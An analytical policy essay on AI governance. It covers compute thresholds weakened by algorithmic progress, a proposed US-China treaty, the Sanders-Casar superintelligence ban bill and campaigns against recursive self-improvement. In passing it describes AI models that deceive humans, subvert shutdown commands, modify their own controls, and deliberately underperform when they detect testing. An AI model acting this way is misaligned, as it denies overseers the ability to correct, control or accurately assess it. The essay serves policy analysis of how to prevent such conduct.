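Even a threshold that everyone obeyed would weaken as methods improved. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026), not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He argues that a threshold works only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that developers can train below the threshold is harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions.

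Suppose a capability takes D operations today, the threshold is C, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of a each year. The capability then falls below the threshold after ln(D/C)/ln a years. Barnett gives published estimates of a from 3 to 60. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and the threshold is 10²⁴, the requirement has to fall a hundredfold, which takes about 4.2 years if a is 3 and about 1.1 years if a is 60.

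Lowering the threshold adds some delay, but not much for the size of the cut. Each tenfold cut adds 2.1 years at the slow rate and less than seven months at the fast one. Under a threshold of 10²⁷, the same capability would be legal from the first day.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap is because researchers measured different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) based the threefold figure on models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the main training run. Aaron Scher based the sixtyfold figure, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), on models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later training. Barnett and the people who wrote the treaty also work at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

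For each level of ability on an index of ten common tests, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The median fall across levels was sixteenfold a year, while an average weighted by his own judgement was nearly sixtyfold. At one level the trend implied a 30,000-fold fall per year, based on models released within about seven months of one another. In the comments on the full post, Scher reran the analysis without two models that a reader thought had used compute wastefully, and the average dropped to 44-fold while the median stayed at sixteenfold. The sixtyfold estimate is therefore fragile. Scher expects a twentyfold fall in the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

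He was also measuring catch-up, the speed at which others repeat what a leading developer has already done. Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual way of counting a distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the original.

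This difference matters a lot for a ban. If someone has already trained a model with the dangerous capability, followers can learn from it and the faster estimates apply. If the threshold takes effect before anyone has trained such a model, followers would have nothing to copy, and compute requirements would probably fall more slowly. The example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be either case.

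The data are poor as well. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and tests become too easy for newer models, so they can't show long trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models directly and got estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about ten. It calls this method "quite unreliable". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree more closely, with figures of roughly three- to fourfold, but one of these is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

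The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small experiments in which newer methods helped much more at larger scales. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than better hardware did. At frontier scale, the same trend would give an improvement of more than 20,000-fold. If this holds, a low threshold erodes more slowly than a high one, which is a reason to prefer the treaty's threshold to 10²⁷. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the result is tentative.

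Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since revised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold, and he attributes much of the gain to better training data. In the worked example, a tenfold rate gives two years, and the ends of his interval give 1.2 and 6.6 years. This seems the most reasonable range to plan around, and even 6.6 years is short for a measure that might have to last for decades.

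A threshold might slow algorithmic progress too, as a shortage of chips probably would. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

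That study probably understates the compute involved, because it counts published experiments and leaves out failed attempts and most large-scale tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If so, a threshold would block some of the most valuable research but still allow a steady supply of smaller improvements. AI systems that do research could increase that supply.

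### Many small sites, longer inference and existing models

A developer could also try to hide a large training run by spreading it over many small sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one developer links several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many volunteers contribute their own machines. Both would make a run harder to detect and shut down. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends countermeasures such as tracking chips, examining company accounts and limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Spreading a run out does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a government that knows where the chips are still has a good chance of finding it.

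Longer inference is a different kind of gap because it can be entirely legal. A model often does better when it reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer made up the difference this way. If that is right, a developer could achieve the hundredfold reduction in the worked example without waiting for better methods.

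The developer would need more computing power every time anyone used the model, which limits how widely people could use it. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might be practical only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching under a full regime. But if the law forbade only large training runs, inspectors would have no reason to object to inference on those clusters. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of governing inference and found that companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself.

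A threshold also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but afterwards a few chips can run it. The largest open models are about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training, and Barnett says that proving to another country that none remain is an unsolved problem. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, so someone could adapt a model that took 10²⁶ operations and remain under a threshold of 10²⁴.

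Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose control and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He considers algorithmic progress, new approaches such as longer inference, and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. He rates distributed training as merely difficult to reverse, presumably because it still depends on chips that a government could find and collect. Most of the reversible problems are political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern makes sense, since nobody can undo the discovery of a better training method the way a government can reverse its refusal to admit inspectors.

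Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may not notice when they have passed the point of no return. For now, he recommends measures much milder than a ban: tracking AI chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated, developing ways to monitor their use, and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

### What the treaty adds

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty meant to close all of these gaps together. The United States and China would lead it through a council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would run it from day to day. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that predate the treaty could have at most 10²³ operations of further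 training, to keep anyone from greatly improving published models that governments cannot recall.

Chip tracking is meant to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The 16-chip cutoff also fits the training thresholds, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if fast connections linked them, which addresses distributed training.

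The treaty lets its thresholds fall as methods improve. In an emergency the head of the technical body could lower them at once, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either China or the United States could block it. Adjustable thresholds are better than a number fixed in a statute, but lowering them can't solve the problem for long.

If requirements fall threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ after 4.2 years, which the largest unmonitored cluster could supply in two years. To keep the same protection, the authorities would then have to shrink that cluster threefold every year, and after another two and a half years the limit would be a single H100. If requirements fell sixtyfold a year, the limit would reach a single H100 less than two years after the start. The authorities would then have to monitor ordinary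 computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and would consider wrong even if it were. Better chips would shorten these times, and methods that work poorly at small scales would lengthen them.

For this reason the treaty also restricts research that makes general AI more capable or would help people evade inspection. The restriction is meant to guard against sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The proposal cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut compute requirements about sevenfold, or roughly two years of progress in one step.

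Research is much harder to monitor than training. The treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and by Barnett's count eight would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people more than chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they propose interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology. Nobody has tried anything like the whole system in AI.

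### Rescue or concession

These additions make the proposal a comprehensive halt rather than a partial ban. Scher and colleagues explain that limiting only compute or only algorithms would let AI keep improving through the other. Their reasoning implies that a compute threshold alone cannot prevent a technology for decades.

Much of the case comes from MIRI, which favours a comprehensive halt and so has an interest in showing that lesser measures fail. But the argument does not depend on MIRI's own estimates, because a fixed threshold would fail within a few years at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, or even at threefold.

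A threshold looks considerably better if the aim is delay. Suppose the largest runs today use 10²⁶ operations and a dangerous model would need 10²⁸ with present methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, developers advance by a factor of 15 each year and reach the dangerous model in 1.7 years. Under a threshold of 10²⁴, they could rely only on better methods and would need 8.4 years. The threshold would delay the model by 6.7 years without any limits on research. If methods improved sixtyfold a year, the delay would be about 1.4 years.

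Looser proposals do worse by the same calculation. A threshold of 10²⁷ would delay the dangerous model by about five months at the threefold rate. At the sixtyfold rate it would cause no delay, because developers would have the model before their runs were large enough to be illegal. All of these figures assume that every country obeys and that the threshold stays in place, since lifting it could release a compute overhang.

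So a low threshold could be worth having even if nobody agreed to restrict research. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They also suggest introducing their plan in stages. But delaying the limits on research is dangerous because methods discovered in the meantime would remain known. If a government adopted the threshold first and the research limits five years later, it would by then need a much lower threshold, and the clusters it needed to monitor might already be too small to find.

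## Bans on superintelligence

A compute threshold weakens every year because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power. A ban on superintelligence would not weaken this way, since it would apply however the system was built. But to enforce it, officials would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it.

The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea to debates early this century, when writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself might soon outgrow people's ability to supervise it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent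 AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban it in both the United States and the United Kingdom. A British ban would matter mainly because Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London, though its American parent company could move the work abroad.

### What the American bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. The bill would ban any system that meets either part of its two-part definition of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the first part covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

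The summary that Sanders and Casar released with their announcement was broader than the bill they introduced, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That same day, OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the sponsors were arguably proposing to ban a product released that day. The bill covers only systems that exceed human performance, so its threshold is above AGI.

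The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A rule like this is useful because training an existing model further takes little compute. Without it, a developer could stop training a model just below the forbidden level and let a customer train it further. But officials would have to predict the results of modifications that nobody had tried.

Besides superintelligence itself, the bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these characteristics. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) together name five: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.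 The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' summary gives as an example of a dangerous capability.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, and the ban on deployment would include use inside the company that built it. This would close a gap in the data-centre bill, which would require federal approval only before release. The ban on possession would apply to people who had downloaded a model, and the ban on funding could apply to investors.

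A separate, temporary pause would cover all advanced AI, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

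Setting up the department could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following March, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their staff. A department of AI would have far less to absorb. "Fully staffed" is also an odd condition for ending a pause, since an administration that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

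The ban on models with any of the six traits is permanent, so it would still apply after the pause ended. A company whose model had one of the traits would have to remove it, and the sponsors' summary says the new department would supervise such removals. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but the ability often remains, and a little further training can bring it back. The Ban RSI campaign would accept safeguards that reliably block a forbidden use, but the Sanders and Casar bill, read literally, bans the capacity itself, which is a much harder standard to meet.

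Under the bill, people could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced closure and legal dissolution, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The bill would also direct the government to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

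### Too late or too broad

A law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before it happens. If a law banned only AI that had caused human extinction, nobody would be left to enforce it. Laws on other dangerous activities also usually apply before any harm occurs. European data-protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen any data, and American export law forbids supplying restricted software without a licence even if no harm follows.

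The second part of the bill's definition is better than a pure test of outcome because it concerns what a system is able to do, so officials could in principle apply it to a system that had not yet done anything. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as hacking and deception, or wait for an attempt. The summary's instruction that the new agency "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence" illustrates the problem, because the agency might not be able to destroy a system that could overpower humanity.

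Directly banning the lesser abilities lets officials act sooner, but some of those abilities already exist, which is Reason's main objection. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so if the sponsors are right about current models, the bill would make it a crime to possess those models.

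A court would not have to accept a press release as evidence of what a model can do, but Reason's reading of the text seems correct because several of the traits have no stated minimum. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, so "deceive humans" could cover almost every language model. A programming assistant that edits its own settings could be said to modify its own functions. The weapons trait is easier to limit because the bill's term, "uplift", implies a comparison with what a person could do without the system.

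The words "could lead to" are also unclear. They may only explain why the six traits are on the list, but if the traits are just examples, prosecutors could add others, and better general reasoning is an obvious candidate. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That may be what he intends, but the trait ban would not be limited to models above 10²⁵ operations, so a fairly small model could violate it.

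How bad this overlap is depends partly on how close superintelligence is. Drafters can set the limits well above today's models and still leave a margin of safety if superintelligence is far off, but if it is near, any limit with a decent margin will cover products that people already use. The complaint that a ban would outlaw existing AI is therefore hardest to avoid when a ban is most urgent. A supporter could accept this and say that some current models are too dangerous to keep. The sponsors come close to saying this when they describe what the models can do, but they present the bill mainly as a ban on something that does not yet exist.

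### A hacker and a mathematician

A model that can break into computers but is unremarkable at most other work would meet neither part of the definition of superintelligence, because it does not exceed people in most domains and could not overthrow humanity by itself. The trait ban would still make it illegal to possess. Security teams need much the same ability to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do, and the bill would take it away from them too.

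A better rule would specify how well the model can hack and who may have it. Congress could forbid general release of models that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and license security teams to use them. Testers can measure this ability by building realistic networks and counting how often the model gets in. They would have to keep updating the test, because a model that could break into most networks this year might fail next year, once the networks' owners had fixed the flaws it exploits. A model that fails this year could also succeed later if someone gave it better tools.

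Suppose a system proves theorems better than any mathematician but is worse than an ordinary office worker at nearly everything else. Whether it exceeds humans "in most domains or tasks" depends on how officials count. If they divide cognitive work into ten broad fields, one of which is mathematics, the system exceeds humans in a tenth of them and is legal. If they use 200 tests from existing AI benchmarks and 110 are mathematical, it exceeds humans on 55 per cent of them and is banned. Benchmarks lean towards mathematics and programming because a computer can mark the answers.

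Officials would also have to decide which humans to compare a system with, since it might beat the average adult at most mental tasks long before it beat the best specialist at each of them. They would have to decide how much time and computing power to give the system, too. A small change in any of these choices could affect whether the same system counts as superintelligent.

The AI mathematician might still break the trait ban, because it could greatly accelerate AI research if it found faster algorithms for training neural networks. That seems a more sensible reason to regulate it than the number of fields in which it beats people, because accelerating AI research is a way it could contribute to a catastrophe. Tests of particular abilities are therefore more useful than a general comparison with humans, provided that drafters choose the right abilities and set a limit for each.

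### What nuclear treaties measure

Supporters of stricter drafting point to nuclear controls, which rely on quantities that inspectors can measure. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough to make a bomb. Similarly, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement, applies its strictest rules to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Inspectors can apply these thresholds without guessing a government's intentions. A ban on superintelligence would need something similar, such as a stated success rate on tests of a model's ability to hack or to copy itself to new computers.

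Clear lines matter because companies hire lawyers to find out exactly what they can get away with. Multinationals routinely do this with tax, often following the text of the law while defeating its purpose. A government can tolerate a tax law that companies largely avoid, but a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one company found a way round it. Fines might not deter a company that expected to make far more from breaking the ban. The Sanders and Casar bill deals with this through harsh penalties, but these make legal avoidance a bigger problem, since companies will spend more on lawyers when prison is a possibility.

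The nuclear comparison also has limits, because the training compute needed for a given AI capability may fall tenfold a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Tests of ability avoid that problem, but a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much safer. A capable model might also do worse on purpose if it could tell that it was being tested.

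Even the nuclear numbers are less exact than they look. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the agency's figure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons, never defines a nuclear weapon. It combines a general prohibition with inspections that measure materials. A superintelligence law could do the same, with a broad ban on the final product and precise limits on the steps towards it. The Sanders and Casar bill has the general prohibition, but its one precise number, 10²⁵ operations, applies only to the temporary pause.

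### Prison for recklessness

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if he knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a researcher who started a large training run might well know that it could produce a forbidden trait. If it did, the researcher could face prison without having intended it.

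However, there is good reason to include recklessness. If the law punished only people who knew that their model had a forbidden trait, companies would have an incentive not to test for it. The most dangerous developer is also unlikely to intend a catastrophe. A recklessness rule would cover the more likely case, a developer who sees the risk and carries on because competitors are doing the same.

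The rule works much better with a clear definition, because a careful developer can then test the model at intervals during training and stop if it approaches the limit. If the definition covers any capacity to deceive humans, testing doesn't help, because every language model would fail. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand or that leaves prosecutors free to choose whom to punish. A trait ban that carries a 20-year sentence but sets no minimum levels would invite that challenge. Congress could reduce the risk by protecting developers who followed an approved testing plan, which would also give them a reason to test.

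### Permanent or conditional

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, opposed the bill on the day of the announcement, even though he had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, may be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and too concerned with hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

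The mathematician example shows that Marcus is right about measurement. He wrote before the sponsors introduced the text. That text removed the word "match" from the definition, so the first part is now somewhat narrower than the version he attacked, but the trait ban makes the bill as a whole much wider. He also warned that the proposal would leave room for authoritarians to play games with the rules. He did not elaborate, but a department with a vague definition and the power to dissolve companies could use that power against firms the president disliked.

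Marcus's claim that America would fall behind depends on whether superintelligence would be useful to the country that builds it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Giving it up alone is a large sacrifice if the country that builds it can control it, but if nobody can, as Leahy and Alfour believe, a country that gives it up loses nothing it could have used. Marcus's objection is stronger against the trait ban, because AI that can find security flaws or speed up research is useful well before anyone builds superintelligence.

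Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, whose proposed compute threshold of 10²⁷ operations was discussed earlier. Aguirre would let developers keep building narrow tools, as well as systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority "with high assurance" that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, only another act of Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence.

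In the near term, the two approaches would have much the same effect on superintelligence, since no developer could yet meet Aguirre's standard. His rule would also be unilateral if only the United States adopted it, so it would not answer that part of Marcus's objection. If researchers learn how to control such systems, his rule would have an advantage, because an authority could approve one without waiting for Congress. It also gives companies a commercial reason to pay for that research.

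The incentive could work badly, though, because companies would have billions of dollars at stake and might persuade the authority with an unsound safety case. A permanent ban protects officials from that pressure because they have no power to grant approval. The choice between the two depends on whether one trusts a future regulator more than a future Congress. Supporters of the October 2025 statement chose something in between, a prohibition that would stay in place until there was scientific consensus and public support.

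The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants stronger safeguards, also had reservations. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but called for a more measured approach. He had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable agreement. Casar responds to people who want such an agreement first by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for a binding national law, but critics could accept it and still want a different law.

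### Passing a law before the definition is right

Supporters mainly argue that waiting is more dangerous than passing an imperfect law. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His plan, *A Narrow Path*, includes a numerical limit on training compute, so someone can favour a broad prohibition and still think that officials need something definite to measure.

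Some people who work at AI companies agree with him about the urgency. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

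These endorsements carry some weight, because the signatories know the technology and were supporting a bill that could shut down their employers. But they are a small, self-selected group out of many thousands of employees. Their quoted remarks are also more about the danger, on which they may be well informed, than about whether the bill's definitions would work.

Supporters can also argue that a definition that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow. Let p be the probability that a type of system would cause a catastrophe, L the loss if it did, and B the benefit of allowing it if it turned out to be harmless. Banning it is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)B. If L is a thousand times B, this holds whenever p is above about 0.1 per cent. Officials could also narrow a broad ban as they learned more, but they might have no chance to correct one that was too narrow.

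This calculation assumes that the ban would prevent the catastrophe and that the forbidden systems do nothing to make people safer, which is false of a model that finds security flaws. It also leaves out how the ban's breadth affects the bill's chances of passing. ITIF opposed the bill because it said more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. A ban on all six traits would give up many more benefits than a ban on superintelligence alone, which would give up only those that lesser systems could not provide. The broader ban would also give many more companies a reason to fight it.

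Legislators can leave some definitions to be settled later. American drug law lists forbidden substances and lets the Attorney General add new ones, and in 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a power to add them temporarily at short notice. A similar law for AI could name the dangerous abilities and have the new department set the tests and passing scores, then revise them each year. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

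Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. It describes superintelligence as able to operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get round human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Officials would evaluate such systems, and developers who did not comply would face daily fines. A bad definition would do less harm in this bill because a harmless model wrongly included would have to undergo tests, while under the Sanders and Casar bill its developers could go to prison.

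The power to revise definitions can also be misused. Companies would lobby the department to raise the passing scores, and they would have more money and technical knowledge than most of their opponents. Congress could make limits easier to tighten than to loosen, for instance by letting the department lower a passing score at once but requiring a vote to raise one. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues includes a similar emergency power for compute thresholds.

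Fortune described the Sanders and Casar bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the data-centre bill, it will lapse in January 2027, and the sponsors could redraft it before introducing it again. They could fix most of the problems with the trait ban by setting a minimum level for each trait, exempting licensed security work and letting the department revise the tests. They would still have to say whether they mean to ban the frontier models that companies are selling now, and then either defend that ban openly or set limits that those models can meet.

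## Bans on AI systems that improve AI

Campaigners have singled out the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, one of the six traits that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban. Many see a ban on this trait alone as the narrowest one that would matter. Under such a ban, companies could keep building data centres, training large models and selling them for almost any other purpose, but they could not use their new models to make better ones.

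### The feedback loop

The worry is that AI progress could become self-reinforcing. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process into three steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour. More labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes the computing power used for experiments. More effort then produces a more capable model.

Any of these steps can be weak. Extra labour adds little if researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, and extra effort achieves less once they have used up the easy ideas. So AI can speed up AI research without progress continuing to accelerate. Suppose one improvement takes a year. If it helps researchers enough that the next equal improvement takes nine months, and the one after that seven, progress keeps accelerating. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find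 them, each takes longer than the last, though still less time than it would have taken without AI. Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, thinks continued acceleration has become more likely but is "far from inevitable".

The campaign Ban RSI warns that in the worst case companies will put AI in charge of its own development, so that nobody understands the systems and there is no time to fix problems.

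AI that sped up improvements in methods would also make compute thresholds obsolete sooner. In the earlier example, a threshold stayed useful for 4.2 years if methods improved threefold a year, but for only two years if they improved tenfold. If AI caused that difference, keeping it out of research would make the threshold last about twice as long.

### What campaigners are asking for

Ban RSI proposes barring large companies from using AI more powerful than today's for research. It suggests measuring a model's power by its cost and by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Companies could still use stronger models for monitoring, and for safety research that clearly does not make AI more powerful.

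An exemption for safety research would be hard to apply. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly as a safety technique, and it later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A company could plausibly describe much of its work on reliability as safety research.

The campaign wants developers to announce a plan to refrain from recursive self-improvement. It doesn't ask any company to stop alone, and the plan could include urging rivals to join or lobbying for a law. About a hundred people came to its November rally, according to AFP, and the campaign plans another at the California State Capitol on 7 December. To people who would rather ban superhuman AI itself, it replies that nobody knows where the threshold is, so racing up to it is a bad idea. This is a fair answer to the problem with the superintelligence bill, which is that officials could not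 easily apply its central definition in time.

The Future of Life Institute took up the same cause in September, when its policy director, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) at once, until research had made it safe. He was repeating a demand by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. By November the institute wanted a halt, and its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes its president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for a law that binds its competitors too. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about extinction while telling investors that self-improvement was its "competitive advantage".

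The institute goes too far in claiming that experts agree this work will rapidly create systems nobody can control. Davidson takes the danger seriously but thinks the evidence "could go either way" on whether progress will keep accelerating. Tegmark's complaint suggests why campaigners want a law, though. A company that sees self-improvement as its advantage over competitors is unlikely to give it up while they keep pursuing it.

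In Congress, Khanna's planned bill comes closest to what they want. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill", meaning one cut down to a few provisions. A skinny bill on self-improvement could avoid much of the opposition to the full act by leaving out the new department, the company charters and the other forbidden traits, but it would still have to define self-improvement. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* instead proposes a special committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research.

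### How much AI research AI already does

AI has helped with AI research for years, so a ban has to specify how much help it allows. At the low end, a program suggests the rest of a line of code and a programmer accepts or rejects it. Further up, an agent (a model that can work on a computer by itself for long periods) writes whole programs or runs an experiment that a person has chosen. At the top, the system decides what to study, runs the experiments and uses the results to build the next model.

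Anthropic has moved well up this scale. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and then let coding agents write entire files. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic has since told investors that Claude models write over 90 per cent of its code.

Writing code is only part of research, though. The institute also quotes Anthropic as saying it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Anthropic says people still set the goal in engineering work but no longer have to work out the method.

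Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still far worse than they are at judging which goals to pursue.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a similar finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. After studying Anthropic from the inside, METR concluded that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

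A ban covering only systems that can do the whole job would therefore affect no one yet. But if the researchers are reading those early signs correctly, drafters can't assume this will last long.

### Where a ban would draw the line

Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. Ban RSI defines it as AI doing the work of building more powerful AI, which is happening now. Anthropic uses "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that can build their own successors entirely, which no system can do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement under a law, and the bills in Congress define it very differently.

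According to Stan, Khanna's bill would ban recursively self-improving models and any model that on its own changes its main goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down. Read literally, the ban on self-improving models might not cover anything companies do today. A defence lawyer would certainly point out that Claude does not rewrite itself, and that Anthropic's staff use it to build a different model.

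The phrase "automate or greatly accelerate" in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover any model that greatly speeds up AI research, even if people stay in charge throughout, and the bill sets no baseline for measuring the speed-up. Today's leading models probably qualify. Whether a model speeds up AI research also depends on who has it. A developer with tens of thousands of chips for experiments can use Claude to accelerate AI research and a hospital that uses it to summarise notes cannot, but the bill would make possession illegal for both.

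Anthropic's safety policy has a more exact standard, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met both conditions, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" do so. Legislators could copy this standard, but they could not use it to decide whether a particular model was legal on the day it was finished, because a company's rate of progress takes months to measure.

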